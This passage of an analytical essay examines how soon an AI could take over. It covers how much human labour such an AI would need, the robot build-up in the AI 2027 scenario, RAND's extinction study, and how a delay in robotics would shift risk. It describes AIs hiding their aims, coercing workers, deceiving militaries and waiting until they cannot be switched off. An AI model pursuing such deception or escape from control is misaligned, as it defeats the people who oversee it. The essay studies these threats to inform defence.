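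Lee doubts that workers would accept this, but they might not know that an AI was in charge. A welder who takes well-paid work from a company with human directors has no easy way to find out whether those directors still make the decisions. Refusal is a stronger safeguard against an AI that rules openly, but such an AI could still coerce workers. Nazi Germany used millions of forced labourers in its war economy, though it needed people to guard them. An AI would need human guards or armed machines.

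### How many people would an AI economy need?

In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Cotra suggests that a thousand people doing unskilled work, guided by an AI through head cameras and earpieces, might be enough to sustain a population of AIs. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. Cotra then explains that she means an economy with millions of robots, in which people only do odd jobs, as in today's most automated factories. Lee still doesn't think thousands would be enough. He isn't sure of the number, but says it could be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions, because the work left for people is scattered over so many sites.

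A rough calculation with invented numbers supports Lee on this point. If an AI economy needed the work of ten million bodies and people did 1 percent of it, it would need 100,000 people. To need only a thousand, it would have to automate 99.99 percent of the work. The number of sites also sets a minimum. Suppose the economy had 20,000 mines, plants and power stations, and each needed one person present at all times. If each person worked 40 hours a week, that would take 84,000 people, even if most of them had nothing to do on most days. An AI could need far fewer if it gave up most of today's products and kept only a short supply chain for a small number of chips, or if it flew repair crews from site to site.

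The exact number of human workers an AI needs matters less for production than for whether people could stop it. If it needed tens of millions, it would have to keep most of society functioning and reasonably content, and it would be hard to hide its aims from all those workers. Cotra points out that once it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. People could therefore lose most of their bargaining power well before the AI was self-sufficient.

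Lee's median estimate for AI self-sufficiency is 50 years, but people could lose control sooner, because he thinks an AI could run a society of willing workers at least a decade before robots could replace them.

### The robot build-up in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known detailed account of a takeover. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and an American company's AI hides its aims and helps design a successor that shares them. The successor wins over officials mostly with good advice and ordinary lobbying.

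| Date in the scenario | What the AI controls | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Advises senior officials; probably the last month in which people could have kept control | People |
| 2028 | Plans new industrial zones where governments waive most rules | Well-paid workers, directed through phones and augmented-reality glasses |
| End of 2028 | Zones that make a million robots a month | People and robots |
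| Late 2029 | Zones all over the world | Mostly robots, with people in a few niche industries |
| Mid-2030 | Everything, after it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Robots |

In the AI 2027 scenario, people lose control at the end of 2027, about two and a half years before the killing starts. The AI might have been able to stage a coup then, but people could probably still have switched it off, so it waits until it no longer needs them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* similarly explains that the attack comes in 2030 because the AI has by then automated enough of the economy to survive. If robots took ten years longer, the attack would presumably move to about 2040, but people would still lose control at the end of 2027.

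The build-up is very fast. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible two years later, at the end of 2030. They expect output of 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. If all the robots in the scenario were humanoids, output would have to double about every two months from that level. But the scenario describes a variety of robots designed by a superintelligence. Factories already make 16 million drones a year, so a million robots a month would be much less remarkable if many of them were simple machines.

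The scenario's doubling time for a fully autonomous zone economy is about a year, shortened by trade with the rest of the economy. This isn't independent support for Forethought's estimate, because the scenario refers readers to Forethought's analysis and basically agrees with it.

The same group, AI Futures Project, has since written *AI 2040*, a scenario in which people keep control for longer. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan pauses AI development in the mid-2030s at the level of AI that outperforms top human experts. Physical growth continues, with GDP rising by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Countries cap and trade computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent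 of Americans still have jobs.

If so few people worked, machines would be doing nearly all physical work by the time superintelligence arrived, so a superintelligence that turned against people in 2040 would have little or no wait for robots. The plan relies on governments using the extra ten years to make AI trustworthy, not on keeping AI dependent on people. The group puts the chance that governments will follow something like this plan at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

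### Does dependence on people restrain an AI?

In 2025 a RAND team tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need to keep operating because some people would survive the first attack. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, many in isolated places.

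The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's finding that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. If enough people died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". This is the best argument that dependence on people would restrain an AI. An AI that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to start a war or a pandemic before it could maintain its own power supply, even if it wanted people gone.

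The argument doesn't cover an AI that is indifferent to its own survival or one that overestimates its robots. Either might attack too early and kill a great many people before its data centres failed. The argument also gives the AI no reason to leave people in charge. The Existential Risk Observatory objects in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, that those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI in control could hire people for any work it needed, and could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

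The Dutch example is only partly convincing, since the German army was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI would need a comparable force, such as an obedient human army, hijacked machines, or weapons only it could use. But the broader point doesn't depend on military conquest. *AI 2027* and Boudreaux's interview both describe people handing over decisions because the AI's advice is good.

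People could also come to depend on the AI. Officials in *AI 2027* rely on it so heavily that losing it would feel disabling. Vermeer and colleagues write that after an attack by hijacked robots, too few trained people might be left to repair the damage, because robots would have taken over much of that work. A power company that replaced its repair crews with robots could in theory still switch off the AI, but it might then have nobody to keep the power running. People's ability to refuse would shrink each year, even if the AI did nothing to weaken it.

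An AI's dependence on people could therefore prevent a takeover or only postpone open conflict, depending on what people do while they are still needed. It would restrain the AI if people noticed they were losing control and could act together. Nobody has tested whether people could do either against an AI capable of a takeover.

### Biological and nanotechnology routes

Tiny self-copying machines might let a superintelligence do without ordinary robots, and Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently give this a very low probability. Forethought points out that small things can reproduce fast. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit fly populations in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Flies and rats have brains, so it is physically possible for something to reproduce this fast and still respond to its surroundings in fairly complex ways.

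These examples are evidence about how fast such machines could multiply once someone had invented them, but they barely help estimate how long the invention would take. The machines would also have to build other, more complex machines, or follow an AI's instructions to do so, and no organism does anything like that.

Experiments would slow the work down. If growing and testing a new organism took two weeks, and each design depended on the result of the last test, 100 rounds would take almost four years, however fast the AI could think. The AI could reduce the number of rounds by testing many versions in parallel and predicting some results. Forethought notes that some research may not speed up until there is more physical equipment for experiments, but says AI might still develop nanotechnology before robot factories.

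RAND's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill almost everyone it infected, so an engineered disease might need much less invention than a self-copying machine. Such a disease could make an attack possible earlier, but it would not help the AI survive the attack, because a disease cannot run power stations.

### What a delay would postpone

Forecasts of an AI takeover often give one date for all of these outcomes. The table shows how ten more years without good robots would affect each.

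| Outcome | Physical work it depends on | Likely effect of ten more years without good robots |
|---|---|---|
| Political or military control | Existing infrastructure, run by people | Little, unless the AI needs a robot army |
| Industrial takeover with human workers | People who follow the AI's orders | Little if they cooperate, up to ten years if they refuse |
| Self-sufficiency through robots | Every physical task the AI depends on | About ten years |
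| Self-sufficiency through tiny machines | Laboratory work, then whatever the machines can do | Uncertain, since the AI could direct human researchers |

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that an AI couldn't take control in any sense until robots had made it self-sufficient. Ten more years without robots would push back the forecaster's average date for loss of control by three years, because the date stays the same in the other 70 percent of cases. The average date for self-sufficiency would move back by much more. A delay could also lower the chance that a takeover ever happens, if people used the time well.

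A robot build-out would be hard to miss because companies would first have to spend months building new factories. Gear makers would order grinding machines, and robot makers would compete for magnets. Cotra would also watch robot hands, and wants to know whether someone could build a great one for $100 million. If cost were the only obstacle to good hands, large orders might remove it quickly.

These signs would show that self-sufficiency was getting closer, but not who was in control. In *AI 2027*, for example, the build-up is public and popular. Agenda control would leave no trace in the trade figures. Detecting it would require people who still understand the subject well enough to think of options the AI had not proposed and check its advice against them.

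Competition gives governments and companies a reason to build the robots themselves, so an AI might not have to seize anything. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would mean four times the production, much of which could go into weapons. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs exploit this rivalry by telling each country's military that the other country is preparing terrifying new weapons. The same rivalry could arise even if both governments' AIs were honest.

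Automation could also weaken people's position in the meantime. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government with automated factories and armies would not need its citizens for either role, much as rulers with oil income can ignore their people. A government that no longer depended on its citizens might have little reason to keep human workers where they could still stop an AI.

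People could use the years before control shifts to test AI systems while they can still switch them off, keep human crews trained to run power stations, and draw up the map Cotra wants of human jobs in the AI supply chain. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building security into robots from the start, favouring specialised machines over general-purpose ones, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They want governments to set up the institutions for this now, because it will probably be too late once capable robots are widespread. But they found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that wouldn't risk a country's competitiveness.
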